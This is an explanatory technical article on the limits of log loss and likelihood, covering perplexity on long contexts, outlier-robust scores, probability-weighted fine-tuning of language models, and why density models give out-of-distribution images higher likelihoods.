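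The Gemma results were noisy. Unlike the Transformer in the theorem, Gemma chooses from a large vocabulary of tokens, and it has trouble counting. It sometimes predicted a new line or the end of its answer too early, which disturbed the probabilities and the log loss. The overall trends still agreed with the theorem, but the experiment covered only one pattern of strings and one general language model, so it doesn't show how often the problem arises in ordinary text.

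### Whether the score or the average is at fault

Researchers had already noticed that a language model can have low perplexity on long documents and still fail to use information from far back in the text. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* suggests that perplexity may reflect only how well a model handles local information. In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute this to averaging across tokens. Most tokens are easy to predict from the last few sentences, so the few that depend on distant information hardly affect the average.

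In a test where a model must retrieve a number from a long prompt, the perplexity of the number's tokens was closely related to accuracy, while the perplexity of the surrounding words was almost unrelated to it. Ordinary text has no marked answers, so the researchers used another language model to find the important tokens. It predicted each token twice, once from the whole preceding text and once from only the last 4,096 tokens. They counted a token as key if the full text raised its log probability by more than 2 nats, making it over 7.4 times as probable, and if its probability with the full text was above 0.135. The second condition excludes tokens that are hard to predict even with the full text.

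Fang and colleagues then calculated several models' perplexities on 50 government reports and compared them with the models' scores on three tests of long-text ability. Lower perplexity is better, so if perplexity were a useful measure of this ability, its correlation with the scores should be close to −1.

| Tokens used for perplexity | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with equal weight | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
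| All, with more weight on those that gain from the full text | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| Key tokens only | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

The score was the same in every row, so the choice of tokens explains the improvement. But the remedy didn't work when each model selected its own key tokens. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) found that the measure became unstable on examples with fewer than ten key tokens. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) reported that, on short reasoning problems, two versions of the measure had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

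Veličković and colleagues agree that averaging causes the copying failure and that a measure restricted to key tokens might avoid it. But they argue that the score is also at fault, because high confidence can reverse a ranking even when each case has only one answer to predict. Each side is right about a different failure. A target temperature would help in the comparison of the 60% and 80% models, but selecting key tokens wouldn't, because every answer matters equally. In the copying example, the network is already calibrated, so it would help to measure the flipped bit separately but not to adjust the temperature. Fang and colleagues' correlation of −0.96 suggests that differences in confidence did little to distort the ranking of the models they tested, but the parity experiment shows that such differences sometimes do distort rankings.

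Averaging affects training too. In a string of N bits, it divides the loss from a single wrong bit by N, and Veličković and colleagues prove that under their assumptions the training signal from the wrongly copied string vanishes as N grows. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an older language model, with more weight on tokens that depend on distant text. After 200 steps on a collection of books, accuracy on LongEval was 46%, compared with 24% for ordinary log loss. On a collection of scientific papers, accuracy was 16% with the extra weight and 14% with ordinary log loss.

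## How a few outliers affect training and model comparison

Log loss has no upper limit, so in a small sample a single outlier can determine which model scores better. When an outcome occurs that a model gave a probability of one in a million, it adds 13.8 nats to the model's total loss, and one in a billion adds 20.7. In the copying example, the string was long enough for averaging to hide a single bad error.

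### One patient against ninety-nine

Suppose the hospital compares two new models, A and B, on 100 patients with two possible diagnoses. Model A gives the recorded diagnosis a probability of 0.9 for the first 99 patients, but only one in a million for the hundredth. Model B gives it 0.8 every time. For each of the first 99 patients, A's likelihood is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, times B's, and 1.125⁹⁹ is about 116,000. For the hundredth, B's likelihood is 800,000 times A's, so over all 100 patients B's likelihood is about 7 times A's. A's total log loss is 24.2 nats and B's is 22.3, and more than half of A's comes from the hundredth patient.

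If the hundredth patient really has the recorded disease, we have good reason to prefer B. A doctor who orders further tests whenever the chance of a disease exceeds one in a thousand would have sent that patient home if she had relied on A. But if a clerk entered the wrong diagnosis, A gave the right one a probability close to 1, while B gave it only 0.2. Once the record is corrected, the likelihood ratio favours A by about 580,000 to 1.

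The likelihood can allow for such mistakes if the models include them. Suppose one record in 1,000 shows the wrong diagnosis. A's probability for the hundredth record then rises from one in a million to about one in a thousand, because a clerical error could have produced that record even if A was right about the patient. The other probabilities hardly change, and the ratio now favours A by about 143 to 1. A stays ahead unless errors are rarer than about one in 170,000. The hospital should still look up the patient's notes, since a confirmed diagnosis would rule out a clerical error and put B ahead again. (One case can't show whether it is a freak or the start of a shift.)

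Another remedy is to compare models by their median loss per observation, or another quantile, which the ICLR Blogposts article suggests because the mean is more sensitive to outliers. The median is 0.105 for A and 0.223 for B, so A does better on this measure. However, A would have the same median if it had given a probability of one in a million to 49 of the 100 diagnoses, which would make it useless to the hospital.

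### How outliers pull on the parameters

Each example's gradient determines how much it contributes to a training update. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, point out that the gradient of log loss is −1/p times the gradient of p, the probability the model gives the label. An example whose label has a probability of 0.01 therefore gets 90 times the weight of one at 0.9. This helps when the labels are right, because the network has most to learn from the examples it predicts badly. But mislabeled examples often have the lowest probabilities, so they get the most weight.

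An outlier affects training less than the factor 1/p implies, because a probability near zero changes little when the logits change. For a softmax classifier, the gradient of log loss with respect to the labelled class's logit has magnitude 1 − p, which never exceeds 1. One badly mislabelled example therefore contributes about as much as ten examples at p = 0.9, or a hundred at p = 0.99. Its share of the gradient grows during training, because the gradients from correctly labelled examples shrink as the network fits them.

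Zhang and Sabuncu saw this result in a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with 40% of the labels replaced at random. At first, the network learned patterns that held for the correctly labelled photographs, and the average probability it gave to the wrong labels stayed low. That probability then rose quickly as the network began to memorise the wrong labels.

In regression, a single outlier can shift the estimate by any amount. Suppose 99 instrument readings lie around 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and someone records the hundredth as 100 because of a misplaced decimal point. Maximum likelihood with normal noise then estimates the mean as 10.9, which is nine standard errors too high.

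### Scores with an upper limit

Statisticians have long used estimators that limit the influence of such readings. Basu, Haria and colleagues (1998), in *Robust and efficient estimation by minimising a density power divergence*, introduced a family that others call the beta-divergence. For a model that gives probability p to the observed outcome and p_k to each possible outcome k, the score is

(1 − p^α)/α + Σ p_k^(1+α) − p^α.

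For continuous data, densities replace the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum. As α approaches zero, the score approaches log loss. With α = 0.5 and a known standard deviation, a reading three standard deviations from the estimated mean gets about a tenth of the weight of a reading at the mean, and the reading with the misplaced decimal point gets almost none.

When every reading is sound, this protection makes estimates less accurate. With normal data and α = 0.5, it takes about 19% more readings to estimate the mean as precisely as maximum likelihood does. A larger α gives more protection but loses more accuracy, and *On the 'optimal' density power divergence tuning parameter* (Basak, Basu and Jones, 2021) calls finding the best compromise for real data a major challenge. Ghosh and Basu (2016) use the density power divergence in a robust alternative to the ordinary Bayesian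 posterior.

Zhang and Sabuncu's generalised cross-entropy keeps only the first part of the formula, with q in place of α:

(1 − p^q)/q.

As q approaches zero, this loss also becomes log loss. At q = 1 it is 1 − p, which has the same gradient as −p. The pull on the logit of the labelled class is p^q(1 − p). At q = 0.5, an example with p = 0.9 has a pull of 0.095 and one with p = 0.001 has a pull of 0.032. Under log loss, their pulls are 0.1 and 0.999.

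The table applies several scores to the 100 patients. Lower totals are better, but only totals in the same row are comparable.

| Score | Total for A | Total for B | Highest possible score for one outcome | Best forecast when the true chance is 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 24.2 | 22.3 | no limit | 0.80 |
| Density power, α = 0.5 | 6.9 | 12.2 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.5 | 12.2 | 21.1 | 2 | 0.94 |
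| 1 − p | 10.9 | 20.0 | 1 | 1.00 |

A does better under all three bounded scores, and it would still do better if the hundredth diagnosis were correct. Bounded scores limit the effect of clerical errors, but they also reduce the penalty for a model's real mistakes.

Generalised cross-entropy also isn't a proper score, meaning that the forecast with the best expected score can differ from the true probability. If the true probability is 0.80, the best forecast is 0.94 with q = 0.5 and 0.99 with q = 0.7, the value Zhang and Sabuncu mostly used. In theory, a temperature of 1/(1 − q) corrects this exaggeration, but no temperature can correct it for the loss 1 − p, whose best forecast is certainty. The density power score is bounded and also proper, since its extra terms exactly offset the reward for exaggerating. With α = 1 and discrete outcomes, it is the Brier score.

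### Experiments with wrong labels

When the loss is 1 − p and there are ten classes, the losses for the ten possible labels always add up to 9, whatever the network predicts. If 40% of the labels change to a random wrong class, a network with an average loss of L on the true labels has an expected loss of 0.56L + 0.4 on the noisy ones. The same formula applies to every network, so the best network on the true labels is still the best on the noisy ones.

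But 1 − p can be hard to train with. On CIFAR-100 with no wrong labels, Zhang and Sabuncu's network reached at most 38.3% accuracy after 2,000 passes through the data when trained with 1 − p, but 39.9% after seven passes with log loss. They proposed generalised cross-entropy as a compromise between the two losses.

They then put wrong labels into the training and validation data but tested on correct ones. This shifts p(y|x) between the source, which has noisy labels, and the target, which has correct ones. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

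| Training data | Log loss | Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 1 − p | Log loss with known error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% random errors | 81.9 | 87.1 | 67.0 | 85.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% random errors | 48.2 | 61.8 | 9.0 | 54.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% of labels in five classes moved to a similar class | 80.1 | 76.7 | 45.5 | 88.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% moved to the next class | 42.7 | 47.2 | 8.2 | 70.8 |

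Generalised cross-entropy clearly helped when the label errors were random. When they were systematic, it still beat log loss on CIFAR-100 but did worse on CIFAR-10, where the wrong labels came from similar classes, such as cats and dogs. Zhang and Sabuncu suggest that this similarity may have led the network to predict wrong labels with confidence. That would explain the result, because a bounded score can discount a wrong label only when the network assigns it a low probability.

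The method in the last column uses the same idea as the hospital's allowance for clerical errors. It worked best on the systematic errors, but Zhang and Sabuncu knew the error rates because they had added the errors themselves. With estimated rates, its accuracy in the last row fell to 34.4%, below that of ordinary log loss. On data without errors, a higher q slowed training and lowered accuracy.

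Under covariate shift, a bounded loss can also reduce the influence of the examples that matter most. It gives less weight to any example whose label has a low probability under the model, whether the label is a clerical error or is correct for an unusual patient. In an earlier example, rare cases made up 5% of the source and 50% of the target, so each needed a weight of 10. If the network gives their correct labels a probability of only 0.05, generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7 divides that weight by about 8.

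### Fine-tuning language models on what they already find probable

Fine-tuning trains a language model further on a smaller set of example answers, usually by minimising log loss on every token. But an improbable token is often just another way of wording the same step. The source consists of written solutions, while the target consists of new problems on which only the final answer may count. Engineers might therefore want to give improbable tokens less weight even if the solutions contain no mistakes.

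Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, multiply each token's log loss by the token's probability p, which they hold fixed when computing the gradient. This cancels the factor 1/p in the gradient of log loss, leaving the gradient of −p. They fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked maths problems and tested them on five collections of new problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in maths, had an average accuracy of 15.9% before fine-tuning, 18.0% after fine-tuning with log loss, and 31.6% after fine-tuning with their method. On a set of olympiad problems, log loss lowered its accuracy from 15.9% to 12.6%, while their method raised it to 27.1%.

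In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) asked when such objectives work. They applied the generalised cross-entropy formula to each token and mainly compared −p with log loss. The table shows average scores in per cent for some of their models.

| Task | Model | Before fine-tuning | Log loss | −p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Maths | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
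| Programming | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 63.6 | 74.7 | 77.8 |
| Medical questions | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Questions in seven low-resource languages | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 7.1 | 16.1 | 11.5 |
| Reading words drawn in keyboard characters | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

The maths results agree with those of Wu and colleagues, but they aren't independent evidence, because both teams used the same source of training problems, the same tests and a similar procedure. When Li, Qiu and colleagues applied ordinary log loss only to tokens with a probability of at least 0.2, the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose to 38.2%, slightly higher than with −p. The improbable tokens therefore seem to have caused most of the trouble with log loss. On the 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, all the objectives they compared worked best when training used only the most probable 10% of tokens.

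Part of the gain in maths may come from how both teams tested the models. They sampled 16 solutions per problem, drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. This favours a confident model, and −p rewards exaggerated confidence. Suppose a solution depends on 20 tokens, and the right token is always the most probable one. If its probability is 0.9 each time, random drawing gets all 20 right 12% of the time. If training raises the probability to 0.99, this rises to 82%, although the model's most probable tokens are the same.

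Li, Qiu and colleagues always took the most probable token on the medical questions and word puzzles, and −p brought no clear gain there. The models also knew less about those tasks, so this doesn't show how much of the gain in maths came from sampling tokens at random. Testing the maths models on their most probable tokens would help separate the effect of random sampling from that of the models' prior knowledge.

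### When ordinary log loss remained better

Li, Qiu and colleagues explain the pattern by how strong the model already was in each domain before fine-tuning, measured by the average probability it gave to the tokens of the training answers. The average was about 0.8 in maths, between 0.50 and 0.59 in medicine, and at most 0.07 on the word puzzles. They recommend −p or a probability threshold where the average is high, and log loss where it is close to zero. In medicine, the choice of loss made little difference.

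Training with −p fails on an unfamiliar task because the gradient is tiny when the right token is improbable. If that token has a probability of 0.01, the gradient on its logit has a magnitude of 0.99 under log loss but only 0.0099 under −p, so a network trained with −p can hardly begin to learn it. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on the word puzzles, a score for how closely its answers resembled the right words fell from 45 to 10 under −p and rose to 82 under log loss.

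Model size may also matter. In a test of general instructions, an automatic judge preferred answers from the model trained with −p in 41% of comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 50% at 7 billion and 57% at 14 billion, after a correction for length. Li, Qiu and colleagues say that only model size changed, but the learning rate was also 50 times higher for the smallest model than for the largest, so the trend across sizes could partly reflect the training settings. The comparison of the two objectives at each size is still fair.

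Log loss also does better when the labels are clean. On OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 95.0% with log loss and 93.4% with −p. After the researchers added what they describe as a small amount of label noise, the model scored 27.0% with log loss and 91.6% with −p. The size of the drop with log loss is surprising, because Zhang and Sabuncu's network still reached 87% with log loss on CIFAR-10 when a fifth of the labels were wrong. The result supports the claim that label noise hurts log loss more than −p, but other researchers should repeat it before anyone relies on the size of the difference.

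A model may give a token a low probability because the token is doubtful or because the model lacks the knowledge that fine-tuning is meant to supply. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, object that weighting by probability treats both cases alike. They describe each loss by its target, the probabilities it moves the model towards at that point in training. Under log loss, the target for the observed token is always 1. Under the loss −p, a token with a probability of 0.1 has a target of only 0.19, because the target gives a weight of 0.1 to the observed token and 0.9 to the model's own predictions. For a token with a probability of 0.001, the target is about 0.002.

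Other recent methods change how the weights depend on the model's predictions. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) writes many of these objectives as log loss with a separate weight for each token. Ordinary fine-tuning sets every weight to 1. According to *PriFT* (2026), one method sets a minimum weight so that improbable tokens still count, while another gives more weight to tokens where the model's probability is spread over many options. The second method can separate tokens where the prediction was uncertain from tokens that contradict a confident prediction, but it doesn't determine whether the confident prediction is right.

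Log loss is still the standard choice, and *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), a study of training on long chains of reasoning, uses both log loss and −p. Xie and colleagues keep the probability weight on the observed token but replace part of the model's prediction with that of a second model, the teacher. An improbable token then still produces a useful correction if the teacher's prediction is better. They report that this method did best in all ten combinations of model and reasoning data they tried. It requires a teacher that is good at the task, which may be hard to find for a language that few models handle well.

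## Why density models can give foreign data a higher likelihood

A hospital that can't rely on a classifier's confidence to pick out unfamiliar X-rays might train a density model on the first hospital's X-rays and send any new X-ray with an unusually low likelihood to a doctor. Researchers have proposed such checks since at least 1994. But density models of images often give a higher likelihood to foreign data (data of a kind absent from the training set) than to their training data.

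### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a density model on CIFAR-10, whose photographs show animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The model, Glow, is a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns each image x into the same number of noise values z. Its log density is

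log p(x) = log p_Z(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|.

Here p_Z is the density of the noise, usually a standard normal, and the last term corrects for how much the network stretches the space around x.

The table gives the average log loss in bits per dimension, which is an image's log loss in base 2 divided by its number of pixel values. A lower loss means a higher likelihood. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale images of clothing, and MNIST contains handwritten digits of the same size.

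| Glow trained on | Tested on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, new photographs | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, new images | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 1.262 |

The CIFAR-10 model's loss was about 1.08 bits per pixel value lower on the house numbers than on new CIFAR-10 photographs. Images in both collections have 3,072 pixel values, so the difference is about 2,290 nats per image. Nearly the whole distribution of likelihoods was higher for the house numbers, so a few odd images can't account for the difference.

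Nalisnick and colleagues also found this reversal in PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, and in a variational autoencoder, which generates images from a compact code. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. Stopping training early wouldn't have helped, since the SVHN house numbers had the lower loss throughout. The reversal did not occur in the other direction, as a Glow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood. The CIFAR-10 model gave the highest likelihoods to images of a single colour, which had a loss of 0.589 bits per dimension.

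### Loss depends on how predictable the data are

Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, split the expected log loss into entropy and divergence, both for familiar data from p and for foreign data from q, under the same model m. The average log-likelihood of the familiar data minus that of the foreign data is

KL(q‖m) − KL(p‖m) + H(q) − H(p).

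The foreign data score higher when this sum is negative. This happens when they are more predictable than the familiar data and the difference in entropy outweighs their poorer fit to the model.

The losses in the table show that this happened with the house numbers. A model's expected loss on a dataset can't be lower than the dataset's entropy, so the entropy of SVHN is at most about 2.057 bits per dimension, the loss of the Glow model trained on it. The divergence of SVHN from the CIFAR-10 model is therefore at least 0.33 bits per dimension, or about 700 nats per image. The CIFAR-10 model fits house numbers badly, but they are so much easier to predict than CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles that their loss is still lower.

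Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, credit Serrà and colleagues with observing that simple images tend to get high likelihoods and with using an image's complexity to correct for this. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) also builds on the entropy account. But entropy alone doesn't explain why a model trained only on images of animals and vehicles gives such high likelihoods to images of house numbers. Researchers disagree about whether the cause lies in the geometry of the data, the design of the networks or errors in the estimated density.

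### Typical sets

In high dimensions, the point with the highest density can be very unlike any sample. Suppose both the data and the model follow a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions. The log density at x is a constant minus half the squared distance from the centre. A typical sample has a squared distance of about 3,072, so the log density is about 1,536 nats higher at the centre than at the sample. Yet samples almost never land near the centre, because that region has so little volume.

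Now suppose that foreign data have the same centre but half the spread in every dimension. Their squared distance from the centre is about 768, so their log density is on average about 1,152 nats higher than that of familiar data, even though the model is perfect. A foreign sample would have a higher density than a familiar one in 70% of comparisons in one dimension, 98% in ten dimensions, and virtually all in 3,072 dimensions.

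The typical set of a distribution consists of the points, or sequences of points, whose average log loss is close to the entropy. It contains nearly all the probability but can leave out the points of highest density. The typical-set explanation is that images of house numbers have a high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs but lie outside its typical set.

Nalisnick and colleagues supported the geometric account with an approximation. They expanded the log density to second order around a shared mean, which gives

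average log-likelihood of q − that of p ≈ ½ Tr[C(Σ_q − Σ_p)],

where C is the curvature of the model's log density and the Σs are the covariance matrices of the two data sets. For a Glow whose stretching term is the same for every image, the curvature is negative, so data with less variance get a higher likelihood whatever the parameters. Summed over pixels, the variances of the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. The formula therefore predicts the reversal, and this version of Glow did show it. Making images greyer, which reduces their variance, also raised their likelihood.

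The approximation is crude far from the mean, and the calculation doesn't cover the ordinary Glow, whose stretching term varies between images. But the calculation does explain why averaging over several models didn't help, since changing the parameters doesn't change the sign of the difference in likelihood.

### Local pixel patterns

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that the design of a flow affects its response to foreign images more than maximum likelihood training does. They studied flows made of coupling layers, which split an image into two parts and use one to transform the other:

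y = (x_change + t(x_keep)) · exp(s(x_keep)).

A neural network computes the shift t and the scale s from the part of the image left unchanged. The log determinant of the layer is the sum of the values of s, so training favors a large scale. But a large scale also pushes y far from zero, which lowers its density under the noise distribution, unless −t closely predicts x_change. An image therefore gets a high likelihood when the layers can use its unchanged pixels to predict the others.

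In the usual checkerboard arrangement, each hidden pixel has visible neighbours, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours in almost any image. A flow trained only on clothing predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits just as easily. The scale was largest in backgrounds and other patches of one colour, which would help explain why images with large plain areas get such high likelihoods.

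Hiding the whole top or bottom half of the image did not prevent this. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, but the second and third layers reconstructed their hidden halves almost perfectly, even for digits. The bottom half of an unfamiliar digit is not enough to infer the top. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that each layer had encoded information about one half of the image in the other half, where the next layer could use it.

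The flows could separate the data sets when the researchers explicitly trained them to give one a high likelihood and the other a low one. Restricting the capacity of the networks that compute s and t also improved detection of foreign images after ordinary training.

Coupling layers can't be the whole explanation, because PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder don't use them and still gave foreign data a higher likelihood. But the more general idea that models learn local patterns shared by most images applies easily to PixelCNN, which, like coupling layers, predicts pixels from other pixels.

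### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, object to using density as a measure of familiarity at all. Changing units multiplies every density by the same constant and so leaves their order alone, but an uneven change of coordinates can reverse the order. If z = f(x) is an invertible change, the new density is

p(z) = p(x) / |det(∂f/∂x)|.

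Suppose we measure a quantity x for each object, and x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The density is 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.6 at x = 0.3. If we record x² instead, both points have a density of 1. If we record x⁴, the density is 0.62 at the first point and 5.6 at the second. The objects and their frequencies are the same in all three cases, but a rule that rejects low densities would reject different objects.

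Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, one can choose coordinates in which the density equals almost any positive function of x. A change of coordinates can also make the distribution uniform, so that every point has the same density. In two or more dimensions, it can even swap the densities of an ordinary point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Knowing the true density is therefore not enough to identify anomalies, even when that density is a standard normal.

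They also construct an example with ordinary pixel colours. Most of the pixels are shades of black, spread evenly over a volume of 1,000 units in colour space. About one in 1,000 is white, but all the white pixels lie within a volume of one unit. Black and white therefore have the same density, about 0.001, so a density test can't single out the white pixels, which most people would call the anomalies.

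A ratio of two densities does not have this problem, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. For the same reason, the Kullback-Leibler divergence doesn't depend on the coordinates.

### Estimation error

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, dispute the typical-set account. They argue that nobody would expect to draw a house number from the distribution behind CIFAR-10, even with unlimited samples. If so, the true density of house numbers is zero, and a model that gives them a high density is wrong. A change of coordinates leaves a density of zero at zero, so Le Lan and Dinh's argument would not apply either.

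They also find the choice of the typical set arbitrary. If we draw long sequences of independent bits, each with a 75% chance of being 1, nearly every sequence will have about 75% ones, but the single most probable sequence is all ones. We could replace one sequence in the typical set with the all-ones sequence. The new set would have the same size and a slightly higher total probability, so a set's small size and high probability can't justify calling the all-ones sequence foreign.

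Another of their examples shows that a very small error can reverse the likelihoods. Suppose the familiar distribution has a million equally probable images, and there are 10,000 foreign ones whose true probability is zero. A model assigns 1% of its probability to the foreign images, divided equally among them, and divides the rest equally among the familiar ones. Each foreign image then has a probability of 1 in 1,000,000, while each familiar one has 0.99 in 1,000,000. The model's log loss on familiar images rises by only 0.01 nats, from 13.82 to 13.83, and 99% of the images it generates are still familiar. With only 100 foreign images, an increase of 0.0001 nats would be enough to reverse the likelihoods.

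Volume matters as much in this account as in the typical-set account. Smooth images, such as house numbers, probably occupy much less of the space of possible images than textured photographs do, so a model that misplaces a little probability on them gives each one a high density. The two accounts differ on whether the true distribution gives the foreign images any density.

Zhang and colleagues admit that their assumption of zero density is untestable. Le Lan and Dinh note that adding even slight normal noise to either collection gives every possible image some density, so whether an image has zero density depends on a detail of how one defines the true distribution. The example with normal distributions proves that a reversal can happen without any error, but images may not behave the same way.

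Zhang and colleagues' better evidence is an experiment in which they trained a PixelCNN++ model both to fit familiar images and to give foreign images a lower probability. Its likelihood on familiar images did not fall. The same kind of network can therefore fit CIFAR-10 equally well whether or not it gives house numbers a higher likelihood, and ordinary maximum likelihood training happens to find a solution that does. This agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues' emphasis on network design.

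### Likelihood ratios, complexity and typicality

The oldest remedy is to compare two explanations of the input instead of judging its density alone. A likelihood ratio test uses a second model, p_B, to represent the background or the foreign data:

R(x) = log p(x) − log p_B(x).

A low R is evidence that x is foreign. If both densities are correct, no other test detects more foreign inputs at the same rate of false alarms. In the normal example, with a background model that has half the spread, R averages about 2,480 nats for familiar data and −980 for foreign data, which separates them easily.

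But the result depends on the background model. If we wrongly expected foreign data to have twice the spread of familiar data, R would average about 980 for familiar data and 1,840 for the narrow foreign data, so the foreign data would look more familiar. Zhang and colleagues describe two ways researchers have built background models for images. One trains the same kind of network on deliberately disturbed copies of the training images, and the other trains it on a large general collection of images. Both methods can work even when the density estimates are poor, because the main network and the background network often make the same errors, which cancel in the ratio.

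The complexity correction uses an ordinary image compressor such as PNG in place of the background network. A compressor that stores x in L(x) bits implicitly gives it a probability of about 2^(−L(x)). Putting that into the ratio and reversing the sign gives the score

−log₂ p(x) − L(x),

where a high value marks x as foreign. Suppose a compressor needs 6 bits per pixel value for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 4 for a house number. Using the losses in the first table, the score per dimension is −2.54 for the photograph and −1.61 for the house number, so the house number now looks more foreign.

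The typicality test leaves out a background model and rejects inputs whose loss is unusually high or unusually low:

T(x) = |−log p(x) − Ĥ|.

Ĥ is the average log loss on the training data. In the normal example, the log density of familiar data has a standard deviation of about 39 nats, so the narrow foreign data lie about 29 standard deviations from the average and are easy to detect. Zhang and colleagues accept that the test can help, but they see it as a correction for estimation error that can work even if the typical-set account is false.

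A likelihood test fails when familiar and foreign data have the same distribution of likelihoods. For instance, we could draw points from a two-dimensional standard normal and change the sign of the second coordinate wherever it differs from the sign of the first. The new points fill only two of the four quadrants, but each point stays at the same distance from the centre, so the densities under the original normal have the same distribution as before. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any score computed on single inputs, there is some foreign distribution on which a test using that score does no better than chance.

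*Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compares several scores for a variational autoencoder trained on Fashion-MNIST. It uses AUROC, the probability that a score rates a random familiar image as more familiar than a random foreign one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means the score usually rates the foreign image as more familiar.

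| Foreign data | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Complexity correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| KMNIST characters | 0.630 | 0.967 | 0.629 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 |
| LSUN photographs | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.508 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 |
| Average of all eight collections tested | 0.847 | 0.908 | 0.797 |

Both corrections fix the reversal on digits, but each fails on something that plain likelihood detects almost perfectly. Random noise hardly compresses, so subtracting its complexity removes most of the evidence that it is foreign. The paper introduces a competing method, and the two corrections might have done better with more tuning, but the pattern of failures fits the theory.

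### Tables of measurements

The reversal seems to be much rarer outside images. Kim and colleagues trained a simple flow called NICE on the normal cases in 47 tabular data sets and used its likelihood to detect anomalies. Its average AUROC was 0.858, the highest of the 14 methods they compared, and the next best had 0.836. NICE scored below 0.5 on only one data set, yeast (0.465), and below 0.6 on four others.

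Their conclusion that none of the 47 data sets shows the paradox relies on a definition that is lenient towards the flow. It requires most rival methods to beat the flow, and every method that beats it must do so by a set margin. On yeast, seven of the 13 rivals did better, but yeast didn't count because one of them was ahead by only 0.0002. The number of data sets on which the flow's AUROC is below 0.5 doesn't depend on this definition, and it supports the claim that reversals are rare. The researchers also chose each method's settings by its average AUROC on these data sets, which a hospital without labelled anomalies couldn't do. Plain likelihood did better overall than the typicality test.

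Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to dimension and correlation. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, and their columns are less correlated than neighbouring pixels. To test the effect of dimension, they reduced images to different numbers of independent components and trained a flow on each version. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and SVHN as the foreign data, AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30. Reducing the dimension therefore weakened the reversal, but AUROC stayed well below 0.5, which means the flow still usually gave SVHN images the higher likelihood.

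When SVHN was the familiar dataset and CIFAR-100 the foreign one, reducing the number of components lowered AUROC from 0.993 to 0.862. More dimensions therefore strengthen whichever ranking the entropies already produce. Low dimension alone can't explain why likelihood works well on tabular data. Likelihood also works better when the anomalies are more varied than the normal cases, as one might expect of faults or fraud.

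### Density in learned features

Researchers can also fit a density model to the features that another network extracts from an image, rather than to the raw pixels. These features may record what the image shows and leave out much of its local texture. Kirichenko and colleagues found that using features improved the detection of foreign data. Kim and colleagues tested anomaly detection on features from ten image and text collections, and the flow's likelihood beat six other deep-learning methods on nine of them. Its AUROC was 0.953 for CIFAR-10 features but only 0.584 for SVHN and 0.501 for film reviews, so it could beat the other methods and still detect anomalies poorly.

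Li and colleagues found that a better fit to the features can make detection of foreign images worse. They took ImageNet features from an image classifier and gave each class a normal distribution with a covariance matrix estimated from the training data. They then moved that matrix gradually towards the identity matrix, which treats the features as uncorrelated and equally spread. As they did, the fit to familiar images got steadily worse and the detection of foreign images got steadily better.

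Among flows of different sizes trained on photographs of celebrities, those with higher likelihoods on new celebrity photographs weren't consistently better or worse at detecting CIFAR-10 images. A diffusion transformer, a newer kind of image generator, also failed to detect foreign images when its training loss served as the score.

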